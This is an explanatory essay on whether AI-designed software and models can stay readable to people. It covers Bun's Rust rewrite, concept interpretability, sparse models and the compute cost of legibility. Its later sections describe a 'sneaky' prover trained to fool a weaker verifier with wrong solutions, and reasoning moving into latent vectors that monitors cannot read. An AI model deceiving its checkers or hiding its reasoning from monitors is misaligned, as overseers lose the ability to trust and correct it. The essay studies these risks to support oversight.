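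The compiler treated the old code as a single unit. Sumner wanted the new code to have about 100 units, which Rust calls crates, so that it would compile faster. But crates can't depend on each other in a circle, and the old code was full of such circles. Agents worked out where to put the code that caused them and moved it, which exposed about 16,000 compiler errors. They then fixed these crate by crate, in parallel. Two of the pressures that apply to AI designers, slow tools and the need to divide work, led to a more modular program. But Sumner made the decision to split the code, so this doesn't show that the agents would have made it themselves.

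The agents also had a human design to follow. Sumner told them to keep the old architecture so that his team could still maintain the code, and he says that anyone who understood the Zig version will understand the Rust one. But similar-looking code can mislead a reader. One kind of check in Zig always runs the code inside it, while the nearest equivalent in Rust leaves that code out of the released version of the program. The code inside one such check added a file to a list, so the released Rust version stopped adding it. This was one of 19 known regressions (things the rewrite broke), all of which the team has fixed.

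*My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (Kelley, 2026) is much more critical. Kelley, who created Zig, thinks Bun's code was already poor before AI worked on it, and he calls the new version a million lines of unreviewed code. Sumner says he read a lot of it and that two AI reviewers checked every line, so "unreviewed" is fair only if it means that no person read all of it. Kelley also asks why anyone should trust the tests to catch every new bug when they had missed so many old ones. He questions the crates too. Sumner wanted them for speed but did not publish compile times, whereas Kelley says the roughly 600,000-line Zig compiler builds from scratch in 16 seconds.

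The rewritten program works in practice. Willison (2026) found that his copy of Claude Code was already running the Rust version in July, and the first stable release followed that summer. Gergely attributes the success partly to a very strong set of tests and an engineer who knew the code well (*What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*).

The rewrite also shows how AI changes the value of hiding decisions. Choosing a programming language used to be nearly irreversible for a project of this size, because the choice affects every line. Willison quotes the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto as calling Rust "expendable" now. But Bun's tests were in TypeScript and checked its behaviour from outside, so they worked equally well on both versions. Parnas's advice still applied at the outermost boundary, where neither the tests nor Bun's users depended on the language inside. Agents may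 manage with fewer internal boundaries, but they still need a few stable boundaries to check their work against.

### How large an AI's modules would be

Bun's old files averaged about 370 lines. The new version had about 780,000 lines by July, or about 7,800 per crate. If a careful reader covers 400 lines an hour, they could read an average crate in two or three days and the whole program in about a year. The modules are therefore small enough for people to follow, but human review becomes a bottleneck when agents can rewrite them all in 11 days.

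An AI that chose its own modules might make them much bigger. A module that filled a million-token window would have about 100,000 lines and take about six weeks to read at the same rate. The best module size under the watchmaker formula also grows as a designer becomes more reliable. But an agent that loads 100,000 lines to change ten of them wastes a lot of computing, and 64 agents can't easily share a few enormous modules. Modules of a few thousand lines seem likely to remain useful to AI designers as long as they work in parallel and reading more code takes more computing.

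Small modules could still be hard to understand if their boundaries suit only the agents. A division that gives every agent an equal amount of work, or minimises compile time, might scatter one idea across 20 files. Parnas's division helps people because each module hides a decision they can describe, such as how a program stores its lines of text. If an AI makes decisions that people can't describe, a module that hides one of them may make no sense to people even if it is short and self-contained.

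## Concepts that people lack, in weights and in code

A short, self-contained module can still be hard to understand if its variables stand for things that people have no words for. Take these lines from an imaginary medical program:

```
if s41 > 0.6 and s41 > 2 * s7:
    order_scan()
```

Any programmer can follow them. But suppose earlier lines calculate `s41` and `s7` from 300 measurements of a patient, and the two numbers predict illness very well but match nothing a doctor has a name for. A reader could trace any decision back to the measurements but couldn't say what the program had detected, and would struggle to guess which new patients it would get wrong. Program extraction doesn't remove this difficulty, because a program extracted from a network may use the network's concepts as its variables.

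Someone could rename `s41` to `infection_risk`. The code would look much more readable and would do exactly what it did before.

### What English labels do

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022) that models based on logic or probability are no easier to interpret than neural networks, though many people think they are. His example is a well-known causal diagram in which the season affects both rain and sprinkler use, either of these can wet the pavement, and wet pavement is slippery. The diagram seems easy to understand because of its labels, but the mathematics doesn't depend on them. The same diagram could describe how the season affects someone's room temperature and exercise, which affect their sleep and then their productivity. With random strings as labels, it looks much less interpretable.

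Wentworth sees interpretability as connecting what is inside a model to things in the world. If researchers find a neuron that responds reliably to trees, they have made one such connection. They would have to do the same work for a node named "tree", ignoring its name. He suggested that people may be lucky that deep learning is winning, because unlabelled nodes at least make it obvious that people don't understand them.

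Labels are sometimes misleading, as with the variables called "residuals" in Google's scheduler function. A reader can catch that mistake because the formula is short and the quantities are familiar.

Several commenters thought Wentworth's title went too far. One compared a probabilistic model with five unlabelled parameters to a neural network that needs 5,000 for the same problem. The smaller model is easier to interpret, but if the two models had a trillion and a quadrillion parameters, nobody could interpret either.

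Another argument in the comments was that engineers who build a probabilistic model usually know from the start how to combine its nodes into an answer. If researchers discovered that a neural network was running such a procedure on a huge set of unlabelled nodes, it would count as great progress. Wentworth conceded that a probabilistic model would be "quantitatively more interpretable", but he thought the central problem was basically the same for both.

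A researcher in probabilistic programming was more hopeful. In most of the systems they knew, people had designed the set of possible programs so that the parts would be meaningful to humans. The researcher also cited large symbolic models such as the Unity game engine and Pixar's image-rendering software, which are useful and fairly interpretable even though no single person understands all of them. But people wrote those systems and chose their concepts. A critic replied that a learned model of the whole world would have to include the colour of tyres, rules about when to wear white, and hunches about which inequality to try in a mathematics problem. Nobody knows how to automatically label in English whatever goes on when a great physicist thinks about mathematics.

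The defensible claim is that logical and probabilistic systems "can be giant inscrutable messes too", which a commenter proposed as a better title. Explicit code shows how its quantities combine, and it may have fewer of them than a network does. But it shows what those quantities stand for only if people chose them or have checked their labels.

### A conjectured curve

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic and a pioneer of mechanistic interpretability, has conjectured that as models get stronger, they become harder to understand, then easier, then harder again. Evan Hubinger described the idea in a 2019 post, *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*. Very simple models are easy to understand, but somewhat stronger ones have only confused versions of the concepts they need. For example, a weak image classifier might respond to a jumble of fur, grass and snouts without having anything that corresponds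 to a dog. Still stronger models form crisp concepts that people recognise, but beyond human ability the concepts become increasingly alien. A highly capable successor system would presumably be in this last group.

Some evidence supports the rise in the middle. Huang and colleagues could extract short programs from the small transformers that still worked on longer inputs, but not from those that failed on them. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) studied a DeepMind chess system that learned by playing against itself and never saw a human game. They found that many strong correspondences between its internal representations and human chess concepts emerged during training.

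AlphaZero plays better than any person yet shares concepts with people, which also suggests that alien concepts don't simply replace familiar ones once a system passes human level. Whether it has further concepts that people lack is a separate question, which bears on the final fall.

### Finding new concepts in AlphaZero

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people lack and tried to teach them to some of the world's best chess players.

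AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search that plays out possible continuations. Inside the network, each layer turns a chess position into a list of numbers, 16,384 of them in one of the layers the researchers used. They assumed that a concept corresponds to a vector *v*, a set of weights on those numbers. To find one, they took the continuation AlphaZero preferred and compared it with continuations it had considered and rejected. They then looked for a vector with few non-zero weights that satisfied

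*v* · *z*ₜ(preferred) ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ(rejected)

at every step *t*, where *z*ₜ is the network's list of numbers for the position at that step. Suppose the list had only three numbers, and one step gave (2, 5, 1) for the preferred continuation and (4, 3, 1) for the rejected one. The vector (0, 1, 0) picks out the second number, and 5 is more than 3, so it passes. Many other vectors would pass too, but each further step and each further rejected continuation rules some of them out.

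This produced far too many candidates, and plenty of them described familiar ideas or a single position. The researchers narrowed them down in three ways:

- They concentrated on positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move. Concepts that explain such disagreements probably emerged late in training.
- They tested whether a concept was teachable. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the concept's positions. After training on some of these positions, it had to do better on others. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
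- They tested for novelty by rebuilding each vector from patterns in AlphaZero's games and then from patterns in grandmasters' games. A concept passed only if AlphaZero's patterns always gave the closer match. This removed another 27.1% of those that were left.

Out of 10,000 candidates, these rates would leave about 175.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn 13 of the concepts between them. Each first attempted four puzzles per concept, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. They received no names or descriptions of the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

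| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. With only four puzzles per concept, the results for individual concepts could easily be luck. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and acknowledge that the puzzles may have varied in difficulty. The grandmasters might also have just learned to look for stranger moves, though players at this level do that routinely. A comparison group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles would have helped to show whether the grandmasters had learned the concepts or only to look for stranger moves.

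In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, so that Black would push a pawn to drive it away, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. A few moves later AlphaZero gave up its queen for a knight and a bishop, normally a bad exchange. The sacrifice leaves White better off if Black has pushed the pawn, and in a losing position otherwise. Another puzzle for the same concept involved pushing a pawn in front of White's king. The grandmaster solved none of the first four puzzles for this concept and two of the next four.

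Both plans use pieces of ordinary chess knowledge. Schut and colleagues tried to describe what the plans have in common, but they admit that it isn't clear what makes them a single concept. They also point out that any description in existing words will sound like existing ideas. The grandmaster's improvement suggests that a person can use examples to learn a concept that nobody has managed to put into words.

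This is modest evidence for Olah's final fall. The grandmasters' games covered 7,857 independent directions in the layer mentioned above, and AlphaZero's covered 8,269, about 5% more. The study uses this count as a rough proxy for the number of concepts. It also cannot show how many concepts people would be unable to learn, because it selected teachable ones and gave them to the people most likely to learn them.

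### Giving people and models new words

Chess players can learn from puzzles, but puzzles would be a slow way to discuss a program with thousands of unfamiliar variables. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose that people and models share new words. People may assume that a model's concept is the same as theirs if it has a familiar name, and a new word helps them remember that it may be different. They can also combine new words with old ones, as in "give me an answer that is good in your sense, but short".

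Their method adds an invented word to a language model's vocabulary and adjusts only that word's embedding, the list of numbers the model uses to represent it, until prompts containing the word lead to the desired answers. The model's existing weights stay fixed, so prompts without the word work exactly as before.

One of their words stood for variety. When the researchers asked Gemma, an open model from Google, to guess a number from 1 to 9, it chose 5 or 7 so often that 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including the right number, while ten random guesses would have a 69% chance. With the new word in the prompt, Gemma's guesses varied much more.

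For another word, the researchers tried to capture one of the model's own concepts. They had Gemma rate its own answers and trained the word on the contrast between the highest-rated and lowest-rated ones. When they asked for an extremely "good" tiramisu recipe, Gemma wrote an effusive one. When they asked for one that was extremely *not* "good", it refused to provide unsafe recipes. From this they learned that refusals rank low by Gemma's standards. The effect was small, however, with Gemma rating the "good" answers 3.8 out of 5 on average and the *not* "good" ones 3.2.

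The researchers acknowledge that being able to refer to a concept is not the same as understanding it. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, took the next step and asked the model what its new words meant. They trained seven words on simple effects, such as one-sentence answers or wrong answers, then put a long questionnaire about each word to Gemma and had a stronger model summarise the replies. To test a description, they put it into the prompt in place of the word and calculated

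share of effect = (score with description − ordinary score) / (training score − ordinary score)

The training score is the average for the examples that defined the word. For instance, Gemma's ordinary answers averaged 42.9 sentences and the training examples averaged 1.2, so a description that cut the average to two would have a share of 98%.

| What the new word meant | New word | Model's description | First synonym |
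|---|---|---|---|
| Answer in one sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Give a wrong answer | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| Use the word "like" often | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 25% |

Gemma could often describe a word whose definition it had never been given, but the description could be poor even when the word worked perfectly.

This kind of test is one answer to Wentworth's worry about labels. An AI designer could document a variable in English, and people could check whether acting on the description has the same effect as changing the variable. But a description can work on a model and still mislead a person. In an early trial, Gemma offered "lack" as a synonym for the word that meant a one-sentence answer. Asking for "a lack answer" cut the average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The request also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose median answer fell from 37 sentences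 to four. English speakers wouldn't expect "lack" to mean "brief". If two AI systems shared many such meanings, people could find their notes to each other hard to follow even if they were in English.

All seven effects are easy for people to grasp. In the same study, researchers trained a word for a harder concept, answers that a stronger model would consider more probable. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time when prompted with the word, compared with 28% when shown five examples instead. People can use the word without understanding what makes an answer qualify.

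### Concepts that a model is ready to put into words

Training a word for every concept would take a long time, so it helps to know which of a model's concepts already have words. The main tool in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, July 2026) is the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of slopes, each giving the effect of a small change in one number on another. According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), the lens measures the average effect of a model's internal activity on its eventual output across many contexts, to identify concepts the model is "poised to verbalize". For example, if a pattern of activity tends to make the word "Paris" more likely later on, the lens would associate the pattern with "Paris" even if the model isn't about to write it.

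Quintin Pope relied on a technique that applies a model's final output step to its intermediate layers. The new lens goes further by covering effects on later output in general.

Gurnee and colleagues argue that the representations they found, which they call the J-space, work like the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists think underlies conscious access. In their account, the model can report these representations and use them in deliberate reasoning, while most of its processing remains automatic and inaccessible. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) locate the J-space in a band of the model's intermediate layers. These two neuroscientists are not entirely independent commentators, since the Anthropic team revised its report partly in response to their questions.

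If the finding holds up, people can read some of what a model is reasoning about in ordinary words, without relying on the model's own account. But a lens that works through effects on words is poorly suited to finding concepts that have no words, and might miss them or show them as a misleading mixture of related words. Language models also learn from human text and have to produce more of it, so it is unsurprising that some of their concepts fit human vocabulary. Training a successor mainly by trial and error, as AlphaZero was trained, would do less to keep its reasoning close to words.

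### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Wentworth is also known for the natural abstraction hypothesis, an optimistic idea about concepts. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, but someone across the room can predict almost everything that matters to them from its temperature and pressure. Collisions scramble the other details before they can affect anything far away. Wentworth proposes that, for most of the world, the information about an object that matters at a distance similarly fits into a short summary, and that these summaries are roughly the concepts people use. He expects many kinds of mind to arrive at them, because anything that has to predict the world with limited computing power would benefit from them.

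This is compatible with his essay on labels, because a suitable concept may exist for `s41` even if someone has given it the wrong label. If the hypothesis is true, a careful investigator would often find that the variable tracked something people already knew about, or could recognise once somebody pointed it out.

Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner reviewed this research in *Natural Abstractions: Key claims, Theorems, and Critiques* (2023). They found that Wentworth's theorems did not yet support some of the main claims, including the claim that different learning systems would converge on the same abstractions. They also wanted more precise definitions and more experiments.

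In their paper on new words, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim reject the related view that human and machine concepts will converge as models grow. They think the gap may have narrowed while machines were approaching human ability, but that superhuman machines will probably widen it. This is also a prediction, and they give little evidence about how wide the gap would become.

AlphaZero learned many human chess concepts without human data, as the hypothesis would predict, but it also seems to have some that people lacked. That may be partly because chess has no noise. In AlphaZero's queen sacrifice, the position of a single pawn decides whether White is better or lost, whereas in air the position of one molecule soon stops mattering. A designer's concepts should therefore be most familiar when they describe everyday objects and least familiar when they describe exact, artificial systems, and a program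 for training networks is closer to the latter.

### Hard to learn and impossible to hold

An unfamiliar concept may just be hard to learn, or it may be more than any person could hold in mind. Suppose a variable depends on ten yes-or-no properties, with no pattern that would shorten the rule. A person would have to memorise 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, which is tedious but possible, since literate Chinese readers know several thousand characters. With 30 properties there are more than a billion combinations, and nobody could learn them.

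A large network could store such a rule, which needs one bit per combination. At the 3.6 bits per parameter estimated by Morris and colleagues, a trillion-parameter model has room for more than 3,000 of these rules. But learning each one would require about a billion cases, and most useful concepts have some pattern. It is unknown how many of a capable system's concepts would be this irregular.

People can't learn some other concepts because they can't perceive what those concepts depend on. Changes to a photograph that are too small for a person to see can make an image classifier give a different answer. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas and colleagues made such changes to images and labelled each image with the altered answer, so a picture of a dog might be labelled "cat". A new network trained on these apparently mislabelled images still did well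 on ordinary photographs. The invisible patterns therefore carry real information about cats, even though people can't learn to see them.

People can still use a concept they can't perceive or memorise if an instrument measures it for them, as doctors do with blood chemistry. A hospital could display `s41` on a screen, and doctors could learn what tends to raise it and what usually follows. They could then predict a good deal, but they would depend on the program for every reading.

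Even if people can learn each concept, there can be too many for one person to learn. Someone who learned one a day, 250 days a year, would know 10,000 after 40 years. Researchers have identified over 30 million features in one medium-sized model, and if only one in a thousand were new to people, that would be 30,000 new concepts. Different people could learn different ones, but a single line of code might use several concepts, and no one person might know them all.

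## What readable designs cost in performance and compute

Even if an AI designer could build its successor from concepts that people know, the result would have to compete with designs that nobody can read. The price of readability is the legibility cost, and it is easiest to compare as a ratio:

legibility cost = compute the readable system needs ÷ compute an unreadable system needs to perform equally well

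The compute ratio is how many times more compute a readable system needs than an equally good system designed without regard for readability. A ratio of 1 means readability requires no extra compute. At a ratio of 10, a competitor that doesn't care about readability can build an equally good system with a tenth of the compute. The ratio may differ between training and running a system.

Many experiments instead hold compute fixed and report how much worse the readable system does. A small difference in loss can hide a large ratio, because each further improvement takes much more compute than the last. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's loss falls roughly in proportion to compute to the power −0.05. On that rule,

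cost ≈ (readable loss ÷ unreadable loss)²⁰

For example, the solver-friendly components that Somani used in his GPT-2-sized model raised its loss by only 2.3%, but making up the difference would take about 1.6 times the compute. These conversions are very rough because the exponent relating loss to compute varies between models and datasets.

### Problems where readability is free

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks that opaque models often perform no better than interpretable ones. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018), she argues that courts, hospitals and others should stop trying to explain black boxes and use models that are interpretable from the start. One of her examples is a short list of rules for predicting whether someone will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged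 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. The list is about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial system used in American courts that can draw on more than 130 pieces of information.

Her explanation starts from an observation by the statistician Leo Breiman, who noticed that very different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. The Rashomon set is the set of all models *f* whose loss is within some small margin ε of the best:

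*L*(*f*) ≤ *L*(best) + ε

*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) cites a proof that, under weak assumptions, a large Rashomon set (the set of good models) must contain a simple model. Suppose that every complex model has a simple model within a certain distance, meaning one that makes nearly the same predictions. If the Rashomon set includes every model within that distance of one of its members, it must include a simple one.

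The set tends to be that large when chance plays a big part in the outcome, as it does with rearrests. No model can then be very accurate, and noise hides the subtle patterns that only a complex model could capture. Rudin's claim also works best for tables whose columns already mean something, such as age, blood pressure or number of prior offences. People did part of the modelling when they chose those columns.

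Pixels and words are different because the model has to build its own concepts from them. A single pixel, for example, reveals almost nothing about what is in a photograph. There is also usually little doubt about the right answer. The handwritten digits in the Turing Institute study fit this pattern, and the trained network clearly beat the simple program on them. *Interpretable Machine Learning*, however, reports image networks that make decisions by comparing a picture with stored cases and match the accuracy of ordinary networks. Their final decisions are easier to follow, but they are still trained networks.

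*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) says researchers can now compute the Rashomon set for some kinds of model and search it for simpler or fairer ones. It concludes that there is often no excuse for using a black box in high-stakes decisions. An AI designer could run such searches with few resources, and a successor system will probably need many small components like Google's scheduler function. Doing the same for the language model at the centre of the system would be much harder.

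### Setting most of the weights to zero

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known attempt to train a readable language model. The OpenAI team trained small transformers on Python code with most of their weights forced to zero. After each training step, the training procedure keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. All the weights are in use at the start, and the number kept falls gradually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remains.

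With so few connections per neuron, the network can't easily spread a concept across hundreds of neurons. To test whether this made the models easier to understand, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right closing quotation mark. For each task, they froze as many parts of the model as they could at their average activity without pushing the task loss above a set level. The remaining parts formed the circuit. Circuits in the sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits in ordinary models with the same overall loss.

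The quotation-mark circuit has nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark, then copies the second neuron's value to the position where the model outputs the closing mark.

Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal from the opening brackets over all the text so far, and treats a high average as a sign of nesting. From this, the researchers predicted that a very long nested list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. They were right, and predicting an error before seeing it is a demanding test of interpretability. Very long nested lists caused the same error in ordinary models of similar ability.

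Gao and colleagues spent about a day of a researcher's time on each of the three circuits they studied by hand, and they had picked ones that looked simple. The important parts of the quotation-mark circuit have only 41 connections to the whole network, so someone might have found it without knowing what to look for. Those of the bracket circuit have 283, and Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace that circuit without examples of the task.

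Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary ones of similar ability, both to train and to run. If an ordinary training run costs $100 million, its weight-sparse equivalent would cost $10 billion to $100 billion. Hardware is part of the reason. Multiplying by zero takes a chip as long as any other multiplication, and software that skips the zeros can't use the chip's fastest circuits, which work on solid blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100 chip, those circuits perform about 989 trillion operations a second, while the ones that can handle scattered numbers perform about 60 trillion. Even a chip designed for sparse networks would need extra space for wiring, so Gao and colleagues think weight-sparse models can never be as efficient as dense ones, in which nearly all the weights are in use.

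Other losses in performance and compute look easier to reduce. For example, many neurons stop responding to any input during training, and better methods of reviving them would waste less compute. Automated researchers could work on problems like this.

Making a model larger while keeping the same number of non-zero weights makes it both more capable and easier to interpret. But the researchers could not keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and training on more text generally made the circuits bigger even as it improved the models. A year later, the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still describes scaling past that size as a challenge. There has been progress on interpreting existing models, though. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights can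 be explained individually, far more than in dense models.

Gao and colleagues don't expect anyone to build a leading model this way. They suggest using sparse models only where they matter most, by training one to mirror a dense model on a narrow subject such as deception. In an early trial, they trained a sparse model alongside a dense one and learned to translate between the two models' internal activity at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for which quotation mark to use and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other mark.

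### Limiting how many parts are active

A less compute-intensive approach leaves the weights unrestricted and limits how many neurons can be active at once. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained five-layer models on simple children's stories. Each MLP layer in their main model has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active can affect the output for each token. Because so few can be active, each one has to specialise. One neuron responds to loud sounds, and another to the moral at the end of a story.

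In the readability test, a language model described what a neuron responds to, then used that description to pick out new examples. Guessing would score 0.5. The sparse model scored 0.866, compared with 0.605 for a dense model with the same loss. The circuits behind individual predictions were also small, with a median of 12 neurons.

The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons per layer as that dense model. It also has to calculate how active all 8,192 are before it can choose eight, so its MLP layers perform about four times as many multiplications. Across 35 models, the loss roughly followed

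*L* = 1.696 × *M*^(−0.038) × *K*^(−0.015)

where *M* is the width of the MLP layers and *K* is the number of neurons that can be active. Cutting *K* from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3%, and making the layers 2.3 times as wide brings it back down. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that large models could afford the extra width by calculating only some of the neurons, though they didn't test this.

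*Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea to a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Before each MLP layer, the model represents its internal vector using only a few features from a very large dictionary. The MLP layer receives only this representation, so a feature left out of it can't affect what the layer does.

Storing and loading a large dictionary at every layer would normally be far too slow. This design instead uses a short formula to calculate each feature's direction from its number in the dictionary, so the directions don't have to be stored or loaded. The formula has to give every pair of features nearly perpendicular directions, or the features would interfere with each other. Mack and colleagues had a random construction that would probably do this, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 suggested one based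 on the theory of error-correcting codes that is guaranteed to. This is a small example of an AI system making a readable design more efficient when people asked it to.

The researchers estimate that their models take 8 to 14 times as long to train as dense ones. The 1.3-billion-parameter model needed 6.7 times as much text to reach the same loss and took 1.22 times as long on each token, for a combined ratio of about 8. For a version with about 200 million parameters, the figures were 9.4 and 1.47, for a combined ratio of about 14. Two sizes are too few to establish that the ratio falls as models grow. The larger dense model was trained on only 3 billion tokens, a little over two per parameter, while developers usually use at least 20 per parameter, so the ratio might be different at normal training lengths.

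Readability improved on some tests. Changing the model's answers took fewer edits to its own features than to those from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates a finished model's activity into features. But the autoencoder's features scored higher on a test of how well a language model could describe them. The attention layers in the new design are also no easier to read than usual.

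The cost also depends on what a readable model is competing with. Many large models use a mixture of experts, in which only a few of many small subnetworks run for each token. These experts normally all write to the same set of output numbers. Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Wide Experts*, gave each of 768 experts its own output number, so that two experts could never overwrite each other within a layer. They compared three kinds of model at about the same compute per token:

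| Model | Loss | Readability score |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 2.452 | 0.375 |
| Standard mixture of experts | 2.22 | 0.268 |
| One output number per expert | 2.417 | 0.523 |

The readability score measures how much better an output number's own description fits its examples than another number's description does. Compared with the dense model, the readable model seems to do as well or better, with a legibility cost of about 0.75 by the rough rule above. Compared with the standard mixture of experts, its legibility cost is about 5.5. The most efficient of the three models was also the least readable, and an AI designer seeking efficiency would start from it.

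### Written solutions that a weaker reader can check

A model's written reasoning can also become less readable during training. In the OpenAI study *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics problems and rewarded it only for right answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways, and late in training they became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging whether it was right. As in the score-only searches for circuits, the reward didn't depend on whether anyone could follow the result.

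The researchers then trained a model, the prover, together with a much smaller one, the verifier:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. The prover receives an instruction to be either helpful or sneaky. A helpful prover earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and a sneaky one for incorrect solutions that do.
3. A new verifier trains on solutions of both kinds, and the cycle repeats.

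Over several rounds the verifiers became harder to fool. By the end, the helpful solutions were much more accurate than before this training and just as easy for people to check. They were still less accurate than those of the model rewarded only for right answers, a gap that the researchers call a "legibility tax". *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the accuracies as 60% and 80%, so the readable model made twice as many mistakes.

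Training worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's compute. When it had only a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the solutions were hard to read. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it didn't become more robust, and the prover's solutions were accurate but hard to follow. If this holds for other tasks, an AI system that reads a successor's work on people's behalf should be weaker than the successor, but not by too much. Kirchner and colleagues say they can't rule out that better training settings would have made training work at the other sizes.

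Kim and Lee found a way to avoid most of the accuracy loss from making solutions readable. They trained one model to solve problems with no regard for readability, then trained a second model to translate each solution into a form that a small verifier could check, while keeping the same answer. The solver got 57.0% of problems right and the translator 56.9%. In their own version of OpenAI's method, a single model got only 22.3%. They suspect that this model scored lower partly because it had to write its solution without thinking first. Their method still needs extra compute to write each solution a second time. They did not test whether people found the translations easier to check, and their solver had only 7 billion parameters.

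This suggests that an AI designer could use any method and explain the result afterwards. That may be enough for a mathematics problem, but the weights of a successor system have no derivation that someone could rewrite and check.

### Reasoning in text and in vectors

Keeping reasoning readable could sacrifice much more performance or require much more compute if models reasoned better in vectors than in words. The usual argument for vectors is that they can carry more information. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most log₂ 100,000, or about 16.6 bits. A vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers holds 65,536 bits, roughly 3,900 times as many.

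That ratio greatly exaggerates the likely gain. A model can't use every bit of a vector reliably, and a model that writes text can already use more than the text, because its attention heads have access to the vectors behind earlier tokens. But information moves only upwards through a transformer's layers, so the top layer's results can reach the bottom layer only through the token that the model writes. Latent reasoning removes this restriction by feeding the top layer's vector back in. According to the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), it may also let a model keep several lines of reasoning in one vector, while writing a word commits it to one of them.

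Reasoning in a latent space instead of in text has had mixed results. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, tested a latent method called Coconut on GPT-2. On school mathematics problems, reasoning in text scored 42.9% with about 25 tokens per problem, and Coconut scored 34.1% with about eight steps. On a logic test that required planning ahead, Coconut scored 97.0% and text scored 77.5%. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) describes a newer method, tested on models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. It beat earlier latent methods on general reasoning and came close to text while running considerably faster. On problems that require tracking a changing situation, it did better than text when the problems were longer than those used in training.

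In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) worked at a larger scale with models that pass each token through the same layers several times. They report that versions with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters matched ordinary models with up to 12 billion. But running 2.6 billion parameters four times takes about as much arithmetic as running 10.4 billion once, so most of the saving is in memory. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) makes the more general point that latent methods often change both how much computing a model does and where the reasoning happens, so it is hard to tell which change produced a gain.

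Text also has an advantage in training. When a model learns from written reasoning, the software can process every token in an example at once because the full text is already available. Latent steps have to run in order, since each depends on the vector produced by the previous step. The advantage is smaller in reinforcement learning, where a model has to generate its own reasoning one token at a time.

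All these models are far smaller than the leading ones, so their results don't show whether vectors would work better than text at that scale. If they did, developers who kept text for its readability would get worse performance or use more compute on every answer.

### Measuring how readable the text is

In July 2025 Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, more than 40 researchers in all, including some from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, published *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a paper on how reasoning in text lets people monitor AI systems. Like the bandwidth argument, it starts from the fact that a transformer can't finish a calculation within a single token if the calculation has more successive steps than the model has layers. On hard enough problems, some of the reasoning therefore has to pass through the text, where people can read it. The paper calls this opportunity to monitor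 reasoning fragile, because latent reasoning would remove the need for text and some kinds of training could make the text less informative. It asks developers to measure how well others can monitor a model's reasoning and to consider the results when deciding how to train it.

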